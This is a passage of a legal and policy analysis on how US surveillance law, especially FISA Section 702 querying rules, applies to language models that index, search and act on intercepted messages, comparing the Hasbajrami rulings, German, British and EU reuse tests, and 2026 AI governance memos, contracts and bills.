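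That description is second-hand. It doesn't identify the agencies that used the filters or how often they used them, and it leaves unclear whether the court applied its 2023 reasoning or went beyond it. If the court treated the filters much as the government had treated the FBI's earlier one, the ruling would mostly be about an agency's failure to learn from a known mistake. But if the filters selected messages automatically, the ruling could change what counts as a "query".

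The government should have published the opinion by now. ODNI's own documentation commits it to a review for release within 180 days, a period that ended on 13 September 2026. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported on 24 September that the deadline had passed without a release. In October, Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded that the Director of National Intelligence and the Attorney General explain the delay by 6 November and name the officials responsible. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) requested the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act that month, got no response and sued ODNI on 24 November. The opinion was still secret then, and no release has been reported since.

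Congress is debating whether to require a warrant for searches that use an American's identifier. The effect of such a law would depend on what counts as a "query". If selecting a participant from a list did not count, an agent could open a foreigner's messages and then select an American from the list of participants, all without a warrant.

### Searching by meaning

A traditional search engine keeps an index, like the one at the back of a book, that lists the documents containing each word. A search for "lathe" finds documents with that word but misses one that calls the machine a "turning center".

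A language model can index documents by meaning instead. It converts each message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that messages about similar things get similar lists. It then converts the user's question in the same way and looks for the closest messages. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the question "Who is offering the program equipment for shaping metal?" becomes (0.8, 0.6), the sales manager's email about the lathe becomes (0.6, 0.8), and an email about a family holiday becomes (−0.6, 0.8). A common measure of similarity multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results:

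- question and lathe email: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- question and holiday email: 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0

These lists are vectors of length 1, so a score of 1 would mean that two of them point in exactly the same direction. A system that returned everything above 0.9 would find the lathe email, even though the question doesn't contain the word "lathe" or anyone's name.

Under the court's reasoning, the four main things a language model might do with raw messages would probably come out as follows:

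| What the model does | Probable status | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Builds an index of messages by meaning | Processing | Whether the index leads to any action before someone searches it |
| Answers an analyst's question from the messages | Query | Whether it is a U.S.-person query when the question names nobody |
| Writes and runs its own searches during a task | Query, if the model analyzes what it finds | Who must justify each search, and when |
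| Acts on a match without showing it to anyone | Query, if it retrieves the match and makes "affirmative use" of it | How small an effect counts as use |

The index is the easiest case. It resembles what the court approved for the NSA, and the court described processed messages as still unminimized. An agency could not sensibly claim that searches of the index escape the rules just because it contains numbers instead of text. It could more plausibly claim that the rules don't cover searches of a finished summary or list, which may no longer count as raw. Searching a folder of such outputs could then fall outside the querying rules, even if the search easily led back to individual Americans.

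The index would still change what later searches can do. A keyword search can find a person's emails about a hospital, while a search by meaning can find emails from people who seem to be under strain. In its balancing, the court assumed that processing leaves messages inert. Each message does remain inert until someone searches for it, but people can now search for a much wider range of things.

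### Questions that name nobody

An analyst's question to a model is almost certainly a query. The words in the question fit the statute's "terms", and the model uses them to find messages and deliver an answer. Converting the words into numbers should make no difference, since the court treats the steps between the terms and the results as parts of one action. It also shouldn't matter that the analyst sees only a short answer, because the answer contains information from the messages.

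Whether the question is a U.S.-person query is harder to say, and for the FBI a great deal depends on it. The requirements of a written factual basis, an attorney's approval and a certain audit apply when a term is reasonably likely to identify a specific American. Compare three questions that an FBI agent might put to the model:

- "What has the sales manager at this Ohio company written to the purchasing agent?"
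- "Which American suppliers have offered the program machine tools?"
- "Which of the program's suppliers seem to be short of money?"

The first should count as a U.S.-person query if the company has only one sales manager, because the description identifies her as well as her name would. The second names no one but is designed to find Americans. The third does not mention Americans but may return several of them, together with sensitive details about their finances. All three must meet the query standard, but on a literal reading the agent would have to label only the first as a U.S.-person query.

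Keyword searches have always had this gap, since a search for "lathe" and "Ohio" could also have found the sales manager. The gap mattered less when such searches missed many relevant messages and mixed the rest with irrelevant ones. A model can find people from a description, so a rule that depends on the search term protects them less well. An agency could have the software check whether an answer draws on messages from known or presumed Americans and, if it does, withhold the answer until the agent writes a reason for seeing it. The software would sometimes misjudge who is American, and the FBI's rules on who counts as a U.S. person already rely on presumptions because of the same difficulty.

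### Searches that a model writes for itself

Suppose an analyst asks a model to find out who supplies a missile program. The model searches for the program's purchasing agent, finds an American sales manager's email address in his messages, and searches for that address. One of her emails mentions a freight company in Cleveland, so the model searches for the company too. The analyst asked one question and may never learn that the last two searches used Americans' identifiers.

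These searches fit the court's account of a query because the model retrieves messages and uses them for intelligence analysis. Under the FBI's guidance, each identifier must satisfy the standard independently, so approval of the original question would not cover searches for the sales manager or the freight company. Someone would have to justify each search before the model ran it.

The requests would add up quickly. If a model ran 1,000 such tasks a week and each used identifiers for five different Americans, it would pass the FBI's 2025 total of 7,413 U.S.-person terms in the second week. An agency could reduce the number of requests by barring the model from searching for Americans unless the analyst approved a short list early on, though the model might then miss a supplier that a human investigator would have followed up at once.

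*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* concludes that, in practice, the rules require a person to start and justify every query. An analyst must have a factual justification before entering the database, and according to the note, current AI probably cannot provide one without first looking at the protected messages. The note adds that the most predictive models tend to be the hardest to explain in advance.

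The first part of this argument seems too strong. A model can read an informant's report in an ordinary case file, write that the informant named the sales manager as a supplier, and then request a search for her. That reason exists before the search and comes from outside the database. The published rulings do not settle whether the court would accept that reason. By the note's own account, the court held that an automated query must follow the same rules as any other query, which is not quite the same as requiring a person to run it.

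The doubt about explanation is more serious. The written reasons that FBI agents picked from a stock menu revealed little about why they had run a search. A model's reasons would be longer and more specific, but they might reveal just as little about why the model chose the term. A person approving the request would need to check that the informant's report exists and supports the search, rather than rely on a well-written justification.

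### Observability as the threshold

The 2023 and 2024 rulings distinguish preparing information from showing or using it, but they give little explanation for the distinction. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* proposes a theory it calls human observability. Under this theory, a court should ask whether an automated operation, by itself, makes protected information observable to people before asking whether the operation is reasonable. If it does, the operation deserves closer legal scrutiny, though it may still be lawful. Otherwise, it needs no more scrutiny than any other internal step.

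The argument builds on the work of law professor Orin Kerr, who holds that a search of digital data occurs when private information is exposed to human observation. Kerr evaluates the query, database and output as a whole. He excludes AI-based queries from his analysis because their inner workings are so hard to understand. The note argues that this caution is unnecessary because a court needs to understand only what information goes into the machine and what comes out, not what happens inside. It compares the information inside to an unopened letter, which is just as inert.

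This theory is practical because an agency can log every answer, alert and file that leaves a language model, even though it cannot log every calculation inside one. The theory also explains why the NSA and CIA systems, which kept their results inside until an analyst ran a query, were acceptable and the FBI's filter was not. Finally, it frees the government from the impossible task of justifying the indexing of millions of messages one by one.

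One objection is that a machine can harm someone with information that no person ever sees. Some scholars hold that a privacy violation requires a human to learn something, so a computer alone cannot commit one. The FISC was unwilling to go that far, giving the example of an algorithm that puts an American on a no-fly list without human involvement. The note agrees that such cases are real, pointing out that automated systems already trade shares and moderate online content without a person in each decision. It argues that the theory still covers them, because people can see that the American is on the list.

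The reply works for the no-fly list but stretches the meaning of "observable". Suppose software at the border reads the sales manager's emails, scores her as a risk and sends her for an extra interview every time she returns from a trade fair. She and the officer who interviews her can observe the interviews, but not the email about the lathe, the score or the connection between them. If the interview is enough to make the information observable, the test is whether the software has affected someone, which is close to the court's own idea of "affirmative use". If people must be able to see the information itself, the test doesn't cover this case.

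Smaller effects are even harder to classify. A model might place the sales manager's messages near the top of a list that analysts read each morning, keep them past their normal deletion date, or lower the score at which another program flags her. In each case, her private messages would change how the government treats her, even though neither she nor an analyst who looked only at the final list would notice.

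The theory also depends on where the automated system ends, and agencies can draw that boundary where they like. Suppose the model that analyzed the ransomware group passes its 400 accounts directly to a program that screens applicants for government jobs. If the two programs count as one system, nothing becomes observable until an applicant is rejected. If they count as two, the information leaves the first system when it reaches the second, and the transfer needs scrutiny. Treating them as two is safer for the 30 Americans on the list, because a log of the transfer would let a reviewer see that the accounts had gone to an office with a different function before that office rejected anyone.

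## Whether a new use of lawfully held information needs a new approval

A log can show that an office received the ransomware list, but someone must still decide whether the office needed new approval to use it. American courts disagree about a similar question for surveillance data. The FISC treats collecting, storing and searching messages as parts of one program and asks whether the program's rules, taken together, are reasonable. A federal court in New York has held that searching stored messages for information about an American is a separate act that normally requires a warrant. Under European law, the answer depends mostly on whether the new purpose is close enough to the original one, or important enough, to justify using the data again.

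### The FISC's single judgment on the program

The Fourth Amendment normally requires police to get a warrant before a search. In 2008 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review recognized an exception for foreign intelligence surveillance of targets abroad, because its purpose went well beyond ordinary law enforcement and waiting for a warrant would probably delay time-sensitive collection. Surveillance under the exception must still be reasonable, which the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court judges for Section 702 by considering the targeting, minimization and querying rules together. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) reports that the court held in 2024 that searching the data for information about an American requires no warrant, because those rules satisfy the amendment.

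This approach lets the FISC see error rates and trends across thousands of searches. The court can also press the FBI to change its software, which a judge ruling on one search would be unlikely to consider. But the approach assumes that the rules protect each person well enough that no judge needs to check individual searches in advance. The FBI's violations before 2023 made that hard to believe. Recent error rates make it easier to believe, but the FBI can meet the query standard and still search for an American it doesn't suspect of anything.

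### Hasbajrami and the search of stored messages

Federal agents arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident and therefore a U.S. person, in September 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received a 15-year sentence. While he was in prison, the government disclosed that some of its evidence came from earlier Section 702 surveillance. A judge let him withdraw his plea but refused to exclude the evidence, and he pleaded guilty again on terms that allowed an appeal.

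That judge had agreed with the government that it would be "perverse" to let agents read everything they had lawfully collected but restrict a targeted search of the same messages. The Second Circuit (2019), the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, disagreed. It held that the government had lawfully collected Hasbajrami's emails with foreign targets and could pass evidence of crime to the FBI. But it treated a later search of the stored messages as "a separate Fourth Amendment event" that had to be reasonable in its own right.

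The court reasoned mainly that lawful possession does not always include a right to search. Police may take a phone from someone they arrest, but the Supreme Court held in *Riley v. California* (2014) that they need a warrant to look through it. In a case from another circuit, agents with a warrant to look for evidence of tax violations searched nine seized computers and found evidence that the owner supported Chechen terrorist groups. The appeals court held that they should have obtained a new warrant.

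The Second Circuit was also concerned about scale. By 2011 the program was collecting nearly 250 million emails a year, so analysts may never have looked at many of them. A search for one American could gather messages that together resembled what the NSA would have collected by targeting that person directly, which the statute forbids.

The judges contrasted this with a detective who goes back to the evidence locker to look through a box from a crime scene, which requires no new warrant. An FBI search of the bureau's own files might be similar if the NSA had sent the FBI the messages in them because they showed signs of a crime. A speculative search of the NSA's whole archive would be much harder to defend. The government had disclosed so little about its searches that the court could not say which description fitted this case, so it sent the case back for the trial court to find out.

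### The warrant ruling and its remedy

Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall signed her decision on 2 December 2024, and a redacted version became public on 21 January 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *U.S. v. Hasbajrami* (2025) was the first federal ruling to require a warrant for this kind of search. Her reasoning had three steps:

1. A search of stored messages is a separate Fourth Amendment event, so the government presumptively needs a warrant.
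2. The foreign intelligence exception could excuse the lack of one, but only if getting a warrant would have hindered the government, and the government had not shown that it would.
3. Even if the exception applied, dozens of searches of private emails over many months were unreasonable on the thin record the government supplied.

The first step in Judge DeArcy Hall's reasoning, that the searches needed a warrant unless an exception applied, is the least secure. The appeals court had said only that a search must be reasonable, and had left open when, "if ever", that would require a warrant. She relied on the general rule that law enforcement searches need one. But much of the dispute was about whether these searches were law enforcement or intelligence work, and she addressed that question only when she considered the exception.

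Her second step is much stronger. Urgency justified the 2008 exception because a live message can disappear before the government captures it, but that argument applies poorly to searches of stored messages, which remain available. FISA also has an emergency procedure under which the Attorney General can approve surveillance immediately and apply to the court within seven days. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York noted that the government had apparently used that procedure against Hasbajrami in September 2011. The judge accepted that some searches would be too urgent for a warrant.

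The government had also stressed the difference between raw and minimized data. She thought this difference was irrelevant here because minimized messages to and from Americans keep their constitutional protection. Under her approach, the Fourth Amendment could still apply to a finished AI-generated list even if the querying rules don't, at least if the list reveals what Americans wrote.

Hasbajrami gained almost nothing from the ruling. The judge let the evidence stand because she found that the agents had acted in good faith, following FISC-approved procedures long before any court required a warrant. She treated any violation in the searches that returned nothing as harmless. She also limited the ruling to this case and declined to say whether searches under the current statute are constitutional.

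The Second Circuit heard a second appeal on 28 April 2026, according to the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group that filed a brief supporting the warrant requirement. The court appears not to have ruled yet. For now, the trial court "stands alone" in its conclusion, according to a critique in Lawfare. The Congressional Research Service points out that even if the Second Circuit affirms, the FISC's contrary view would still let agencies search without a warrant. Agencies would risk having federal trial courts in the circuit exclude what the searches found. That risk matters much less to an agent who wants to know whom to watch than to one who is building a prosecution.

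### Krent, Kerr and limits on use

Both American positions concern whether looking at the data was lawful. Some scholars would regulate what the government does with information after it has looked. Harold Krent, a law professor, argued in *Of Diaries and Data Banks* (1995) that whether a seizure is reasonable depends partly on how the government later uses what it took. In his view, if police take a diary for one reason, that reason should limit what they may do with it afterwards.

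In *Executing Warrants for Digital Evidence* (2015), Orin Kerr argues that agents with a warrant should be allowed to search everything on a computer but not to use files the warrant does not cover. Agents usually have to take or copy the whole computer because they cannot sort the files on the spot, and telling them where they may look does little good because evidence could be in any file. Kerr considers keeping a copy of someone's files a continuing seizure. In his view, keeping the irrelevant files is justified only because they are mixed up with the relevant ones, and that justification fails once agents use them for something else.

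Similarly, the NSA holds the Ohio sales manager's emails because they were in the purchasing agent's mailbox, and the need to follow his missile program justifies keeping them. On Kerr's reasoning, that need would not justify using them in a tax case against her employer. But FISA expressly allows this kind of reuse, since it lets agencies keep and share evidence of any crime.

Courts have had reasons to hesitate before requiring a new approval for a new use of lawfully held information. The Fourth Amendment mentions searches and seizures but not use, and police may ordinarily act on whatever they see from a place where they are entitled to be. A detective also cannot forget what he has read. If a rule stopped him from using it, he might look for another way to investigate the same suspect, and the suspect would have trouble proving where the idea came from.

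The Second Circuit avoided this question in *United States v. Ganias*. In 2003 Army investigators copied an accountant's hard drives while investigating one of his clients, and they kept all the files. In 2006 tax investigators obtained a warrant to search the copies for evidence against the accountant. In 2016 the full court upheld his conviction because the agents had acted in good faith, without deciding whether the government could keep the files for so long. As in *Hasbajrami*, the evidence remained usable. A limit on later use will deter few people if the first office to break it can always claim it did not know about the limit.

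### The tied vote of 2024 and the bills of 2026

Congress itself has come close to requiring a warrant. On 12 April 2024, the House of Representatives voted on an amendment by Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, that would have required a warrant before a search for an American. It made exceptions for emergencies, for people who consented and for some searches aimed at malicious software. The amendment failed on a tie vote of 212 to 212. Both parties were split, with 128 Republicans and 84 Democrats voting for it and 86 Republicans and 126 Democrats voting against it.

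The Congressional Research Service lists three bills from 2026, S. 3893, S. 4082 and H.R. 7901, that would require a warrant for access to Americans' information. The dispute over warrants contributed to the program's lapse. On 11 June, an extension that needed a two-thirds majority failed in the House by 198 votes to 218. *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers* (DeCamp, 2026) quotes Thomas Massie, one of 19 Republicans who voted no, demanding a warrant requirement in return for Republican votes. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* describes a joint letter from November in which more than 25 civil society groups asked for a warrant or other court order to be required. Senator Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

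The case for a warrant is that the person who wants the information should not be the one who decides whether the reason is good enough. An FBI attorney who approves a search is more detached than the agent but works for the same bureau, while a judge is outside it. EFF (2026) says it has asked for a warrant requirement every time the program has come up for renewal.

The main objection to requiring a warrant is that searches come too early in an investigation. ODNI says that agencies often search for information about an American as the first step in assessing a threat, when they may not have probable cause. A warrant is even harder to get when the search is about a victim. If the FBI wants to know whether foreign hackers have broken into a hospital's network, it has no reason to think that the hospital has done anything wrong. An exception for consent would help if agents could ask the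 hospital first, but they may not yet know which hospital to ask.

How serious this is depends on what the judge must find, though both sides talk about "a warrant" as if it were a single standard. An ordinary criminal warrant requires probable cause that the place contains evidence, and the owner may be innocent. An order under Title I of FISA requires probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, which would rule out almost every victim.

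The government also warned in *Hasbajrami* that the FISC would face a "staggering burden" if every search needed a warrant. This argument was stronger a few years ago. The FBI's 119,383 U.S.-person terms in 2022 would have meant about 2,300 applications a week, whereas the 7,413 in 2025 would have meant about 143. This is still a lot for eleven judges who also sit in other courts. The SAFE Act, a bill senators first proposed in 2024, would have reduced the number further by requiring an order only when officials wanted to read the contents a search had returned. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (2026) objects that this year's SAFE Act and a companion reform bill repackage ideas that Congress rejected in 2024. They do, although the 2024 vote was tied.

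Supporters of the program often cite the government's figure that more than 60% of the President's Daily Brief relies on Section 702 information. That figure covers the whole program, most of which does not involve searches for information about Americans, so it is little help in judging how much a warrant requirement for those searches would hinder intelligence work.

A warrant rule would also leave gaps. The bills protect only U.S. persons. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* observes that the proposal largely addresses concerns more than a decade old, while agencies have probably been using AI tools on the data for several years. A warrant requirement tied to an American's name or address would not cover queries that name nobody, or cases where one office emails a finished list to another.

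### Germany's test of hypothetical re-collection

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set out a rule for such transfers in an April 2016 judgment on the powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office. An authority may generally keep using data for the task it collected them for, to protect the same interests, even if the data serve only as a lead. If it wants to use them for another purpose, or give them to an office that does, the court asks whether the government could lawfully collect the same data again for that purpose by equally intrusive means.

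The new purpose must therefore be serious enough to justify the original method. Police who tapped a phone to prevent a bombing could not use the recordings to pursue a minor tax offense, because they could not have tapped a phone for that. The data must also provide a specific starting point for an investigation. The new case usually does not have to involve a danger as concrete as the one that justified the original collection, unless the data came from bugging a home or secretly searching a computer.

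FISA's exception for evidence of crime has no comparable test of seriousness. Section 702 forbids agencies to target Americans, so the government could not have used it to collect the sales manager's emails for a case against her. It would have needed an individual order based on probable cause. If the United States adopted the German rule and applied it strictly, the effect would therefore be close to the New York court's warrant requirement, but no one would have to decide whether a search had occurred.

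The German court went further in February 2023, when it held two state laws unconstitutional. The laws, in Hesse and Hamburg, let police automatically link and analyze their stored data, and Hesse was already doing so with software from the American company Palantir. The court reasoned that linking lawfully held records can produce new and revealing knowledge about people, so the analysis is a separate intrusion from the original collection. How serious that intrusion is depends on the amount and kind of data and on the method. Self-learning systems and open-ended searches raise particular concerns, as does including witnesses and other people whom nobody suspects.

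The two laws set few limits on data or methods, so the court said police could use such powers only against a sufficiently specific danger to especially important interests. A legislature that wanted a lower threshold would have to restrict what the software could do. The court voided Hamburg's law and let Hesse keep using its law, under conditions, until the end of September 2023.

The FISC was much less strict about automated handling when it approved the NSA's processing rules two months later, though the NSA's system showed analysts nothing until they ran a proper query. Under the German judges' reasoning, using the model to pick out the 400 accounts in the ransomware case would have needed its own justification before any second office asked for the list.

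### Named purposes in Britain and compatible purposes in the EU

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a warrant for bulk interception must state in advance the "operational purposes" for which staff may examine the material. These purposes must be more detailed than the broad grounds in the act, such as national security. A minister issues the warrant, a judicial commissioner must approve it, and it lasts six months. An analyst may select a message only if doing so is proportionate and necessary for one of the stated purposes. The analyst generally needs a further warrant to look for the messages of someone known to be in the British Islands (the UK, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man).

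This gives an analyst a clear question to answer before opening anything. Its weakness is that the agencies keep a secret master list of purposes, and the act allows a single warrant to include all of them. A parliamentary committee receives the list every three months and the prime minister reviews it every year, but outsiders cannot tell how much it excludes. The purpose test applies when someone selects a message for examination, but looser rules cover what happens to the resulting report.

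The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation is more flexible. An organization may not use personal data in a way that is incompatible with the purpose for which it collected them. To decide whether a new purpose is compatible, it must consider:

- any link between the old and new purposes;
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned;
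- how sensitive the data are;
- the possible consequences for those people;
- safeguards such as encryption.

The EU's Court of Justice applied this test in 2022 to Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider that had copied customer records into a test database to fix a fault and then forgotten to delete it. The court accepted that testing could be compatible with the original purpose of serving customers. But it ruled that Digi could not keep the copy after finishing the tests, even if the testing was compatible.

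The compatibility test allows sensible uses that nobody foresaw, and it protects people of any nationality. But an organization can easily decide in its own favor, because it makes the first judgment itself. The regulation also lets a new purpose go ahead with the person's consent, or under a law that is necessary and proportionate for certain public aims. It does not cover national security. Police work comes under a separate directive, which allows data to serve another law enforcement purpose if a law authorizes the new use and that use is necessary and proportionate. The compatibility test is therefore weakest in the police and national security offices most likely to want the ransomware list.

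### The taxpayer addresses

An American dispute over tax records brought a legal limit on use into open court. Section 6103 of the tax code makes tax information confidential unless an exception applies. One exception lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) give some information to federal officers who are personally and directly engaged in a criminal investigation unrelated to tax. Their request must state the taxpayer's name and address, the tax period, the law they are enforcing and why the information is relevant.

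In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed on a procedure for the IRS to supply addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Immigrant groups sued, but in May a federal judge in Washington, Dabney Friedrich, refused to block the agreement because its text followed the statutory exception. An appeals court upheld her decision in February 2026.

Under the agreement, ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied roughly 47,000 in August 2025. In November, another judge in the same court, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, found that the disclosure was probably unlawful and suspended the sharing policy. The following February, she wrote that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times by releasing a person's address when ICE had not properly supplied an address for that person. That month, a judge in Massachusetts, Indira Talwani,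 also barred ICE from using the information it had received.

The requirement to supply an address mattered a lot. It is written for investigators who already know whom they are looking for, so it hinders the use of tax records to locate people in bulk. A judge could check whether it had been met without deciding whether immigration enforcement was a good reason to use the records. The plaintiffs also had a published agreement to challenge, whereas people whose names the FBI searches for under Section 702 rarely learn of the search.

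Litigation also had clear limits. The rulings came months after the addresses had left the IRS, and only the order against ICE dealt directly with the office that now held them. The agreement's text had passed one court's review before any addresses moved, and the violations came to light only when another judge examined ICE's actual request.

### Applying the tests to the ransomware list

Suppose that the second office wants to use the list of 400 accounts, including the 30 that belong to Americans. Each test would direct attention to a different fact:

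| Test | Question about the second use | Likely effect on the list |
|---|---|---|
| FISC: the program as a whole | Do the approved rules cover this use, and do they work in practice? | No new approval if the office follows the rules, which may not cover a finished list |
| Second Circuit (2019) | Is this search reasonable in itself, given who is searching what? | Easier for the original team than for an unrelated office |
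| New York trial court | Is there a warrant, or a reason why getting one would cause harmful delay? | A warrant to search for any of the 30, except perhaps during a live attack |
| Krent and Kerr | Does the reason for obtaining the information also justify this use? | Work on the ransomware group passes; screening job applicants fails |
| German court | Could the government collect this afresh for the new purpose? Was the analysis itself justified? | Investigating serious extortion may pass; minor offenses fail |
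| British act | Did the approval name this purpose? | Depends on how broadly someone wrote the purposes |
| EU regulation | Are the purposes compatible, considering the effect on the people concerned? | Warning victims probably passes; opening files on them is doubtful |
| US tax statute | Does the request meet every condition in the law? | The office must identify each person and give a reason; it cannot ask for everyone |

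The tests from *Hasbajrami* apply to searches. If the first office sends the list as an attachment, the second office may never search anything, and a court would have to decide whether reading 30 names on a list counts as a search. The purpose tests avoid this problem because they apply to the transfer.

However, these tests have trouble with benign uses. The German test measures the importance of the new purpose, so it could favor prosecuting an accomplice over warning a small company about a modest ransom demand. The EU's factors handle that case better, since a warning helps the person it concerns. But they leave more room for an official to argue that investigating the same company is also closely linked to fighting ransomware.

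Most of these tests were written to decide only who may use information that is assumed to be accurate, but an AI output may be wrong. If the model mistakenly put a ransom negotiator on the list, a warrant application that relied on the list would repeat the mistake, and a judge could approve a search on a false basis. The second office would have to show how the model connected the negotiator with the group before anyone could sensibly apply any of these tests.

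## Use rules for the outputs of approved AI tasks

US agencies have rules about which AI systems they may use and which uses are unlawful, but far fewer about what may be done with a list or a score once an approved task has produced it. Where rules on outputs exist, the agency that wants to use the output often enforces them itself.

### Government policy in 2026

The Biden administration's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set detailed policy for AI in national security systems, the computer systems that agencies use for intelligence, military and similar work. It required agencies to catalog and monitor high-impact uses, and EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* notes that it also prohibited some uses. But it was only a policy, so a new president could cancel it. In June 2026,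 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the memo behind the framework "and associated guidance".

The framework might not have settled the ransomware case anyway. Just Security argues that the framework never addressed how language models weaken the rules on retention, masking and searching.

The new memo forbids agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance with privacy law. EPIC complains that it gives agencies little information on how to comply. That is a fair description of the memo itself, but the White House also ordered a more detailed governance policy within 90 days. The memo creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so an official who misuses the ransomware list answers to a superior, who may have asked for it.

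Other parts of the memo encourage sharing. Agencies that customize or develop AI technologies must make them available to other national security agencies "to support multiple missions where possible", and several agencies must start "joint AI data and model exchanges". Sharing makes sense when ten offices would otherwise build the same translation tool. But the exchanges could also make it easier to pass on what a model has found, and the memo does not distinguish general tools from lists of people.

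Civilian agencies follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. The memo requires strong safeguards for privacy and civil liberties, which OMB and the agencies themselves enforce. It does not cover national security systems.

Secrecy rules also apply to many outputs. ISOO's *Responsible Use of CNSI and CUI with AI* (2026), a notice from the office that oversees classification, gives agencies guidance on handling classified and other controlled information with AI tools. An agency can withdraw the clearance of someone who mishandles secrets. But someone with the right clearance may still want the list for a purpose nobody approved.

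The Privacy Act of 1974 comes closer to a general rule on reuse. It limits the disclosure of government records about citizens and permanent residents, and people can sue over some violations. However, an agency may share a record for a "routine use" compatible with the reason for collecting it, and the agency writes its own list of routine uses. The act covers only records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or another personal identifier. If officials filed the ransomware list under the group's name and always retrieved it that way, the act might not apply.

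The protection is even weaker if the messages were collected under Executive Order 12333, which governs much of the surveillance abroad that FISA does not cover. The order lets agencies collect data in bulk, without a specific target. Just Security points out that the executive branch alone writes and supervises the rules for this data. The FBI has no specific rules for searching it for Americans and needs only a "valid purpose" that complies with the law. No court supervises the program, so none would review what happened to the list.

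### Limits in AI companies' contracts

AI companies can also restrict how customers use their products. GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* describes a budget office memo that requires companies selling AI to federal agencies to supply acceptable use policies. In 2026, the question of how much such limits constrain the Pentagon as a customer went to court.

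The Defense Department awarded $200 million contracts in July 2025 to companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. According to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*, the Pentagon replied that its guidelines already prohibited both, but Anthropic thought they had loopholes. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic sued over both designations.

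Courts have split over two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one in August as "unlawful retaliation". A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found that designation reasonable and took seriously the prospect of a restricted model shutting down during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering an appeal to the full court.

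Even Judge Lin's ruling does not let a company control what the military does. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the ruling leaves the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and buy a different model. The company may keep its limits but lose the customer, who can then do the same work with a competitor's product.

The disputed limit probably would not have covered the ransomware list anyway. Just Security explains that the government does not consider Section 702 "mass domestic surveillance" because its targets are foreigners abroad, and *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* notes that Anthropic continues to support foreign intelligence uses of its models. Both sides might well have accepted the original task. They disagreed about what the model could do for the military, but the problem with the list begins when a person in another office reads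 it.

Contract terms also have legal weaknesses. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that AI companies' terms of use are hard to enforce because copyright probably does not protect a model's outputs and may not protect its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior). A license normally gives permission to use something the licensor owns, so if the company owns nothing in the output, it is unclear what it is licensing. The company could sue for breach of contract instead, but some courts will not enforce a term that forbids copying material that copyright does not protect. Federal laws against computer hacking and breaking digital locks offer little more help.

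Henderson and Lemley's most important point for reuse is that a company's terms bind only the people who deal with the company and do not "run with" the output. A state police force that received the ransomware list from the FBI would not have agreed to any terms. Henderson and Lemley mainly discuss standard terms for the general public. A negotiated defense contract should be easier to enforce against the agency that signed it, but it still would not bind later recipients.

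Henderson and Lemley found that companies had enforced their terms only by suspending some accounts, never by seeking damages or a court order. The White House memo rules out suspension for AI systems on which military and intelligence staff depend, because it requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable those systems or prevent their use. This requirement is sensible, since a supplier should not be able to switch off a system in the middle of a rescue, but it means the government itself has to provide any effective limit on reuse. Henderson and Lemley also prefer statutes to private terms for deciding which uses of AI to forbid.

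### Bills in Congress

A statute would be harder to cancel than a White House policy. The bills introduced in 2026 mostly concern the Pentagon, which includes the NSA but not the FBI or the CIA. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, compares three bills by Democratic senators. The House Rules Committee (2026) published a related amendment to the annual defense bill. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a later proposal.

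| Proposal | Limit most relevant to reuse | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin, March) | No AI monitoring or profiling of people in the United States without an individualized legal basis | The text creates no penalty and no right to sue, so mainly the Pentagon and congressional committees |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand, June) | Restrictions on domestic surveillance, and senior approval for "high-consequence actions" | Senior Pentagon officials |
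| HALO Act (Schiff, June) | No AI profiling based solely on constitutionally protected activities, including in support for other agencies | The Pentagon, with protected channels for staff who report misuse |
| Amendment to the House defense bill (June) | No money for AI used in domestic surveillance that would require a warrant if police did it | Congress, through its control of spending |
| Bipartisan Senate bill (October) | Reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors | The defense secretary, for the reports; compliance with the guidance is optional |

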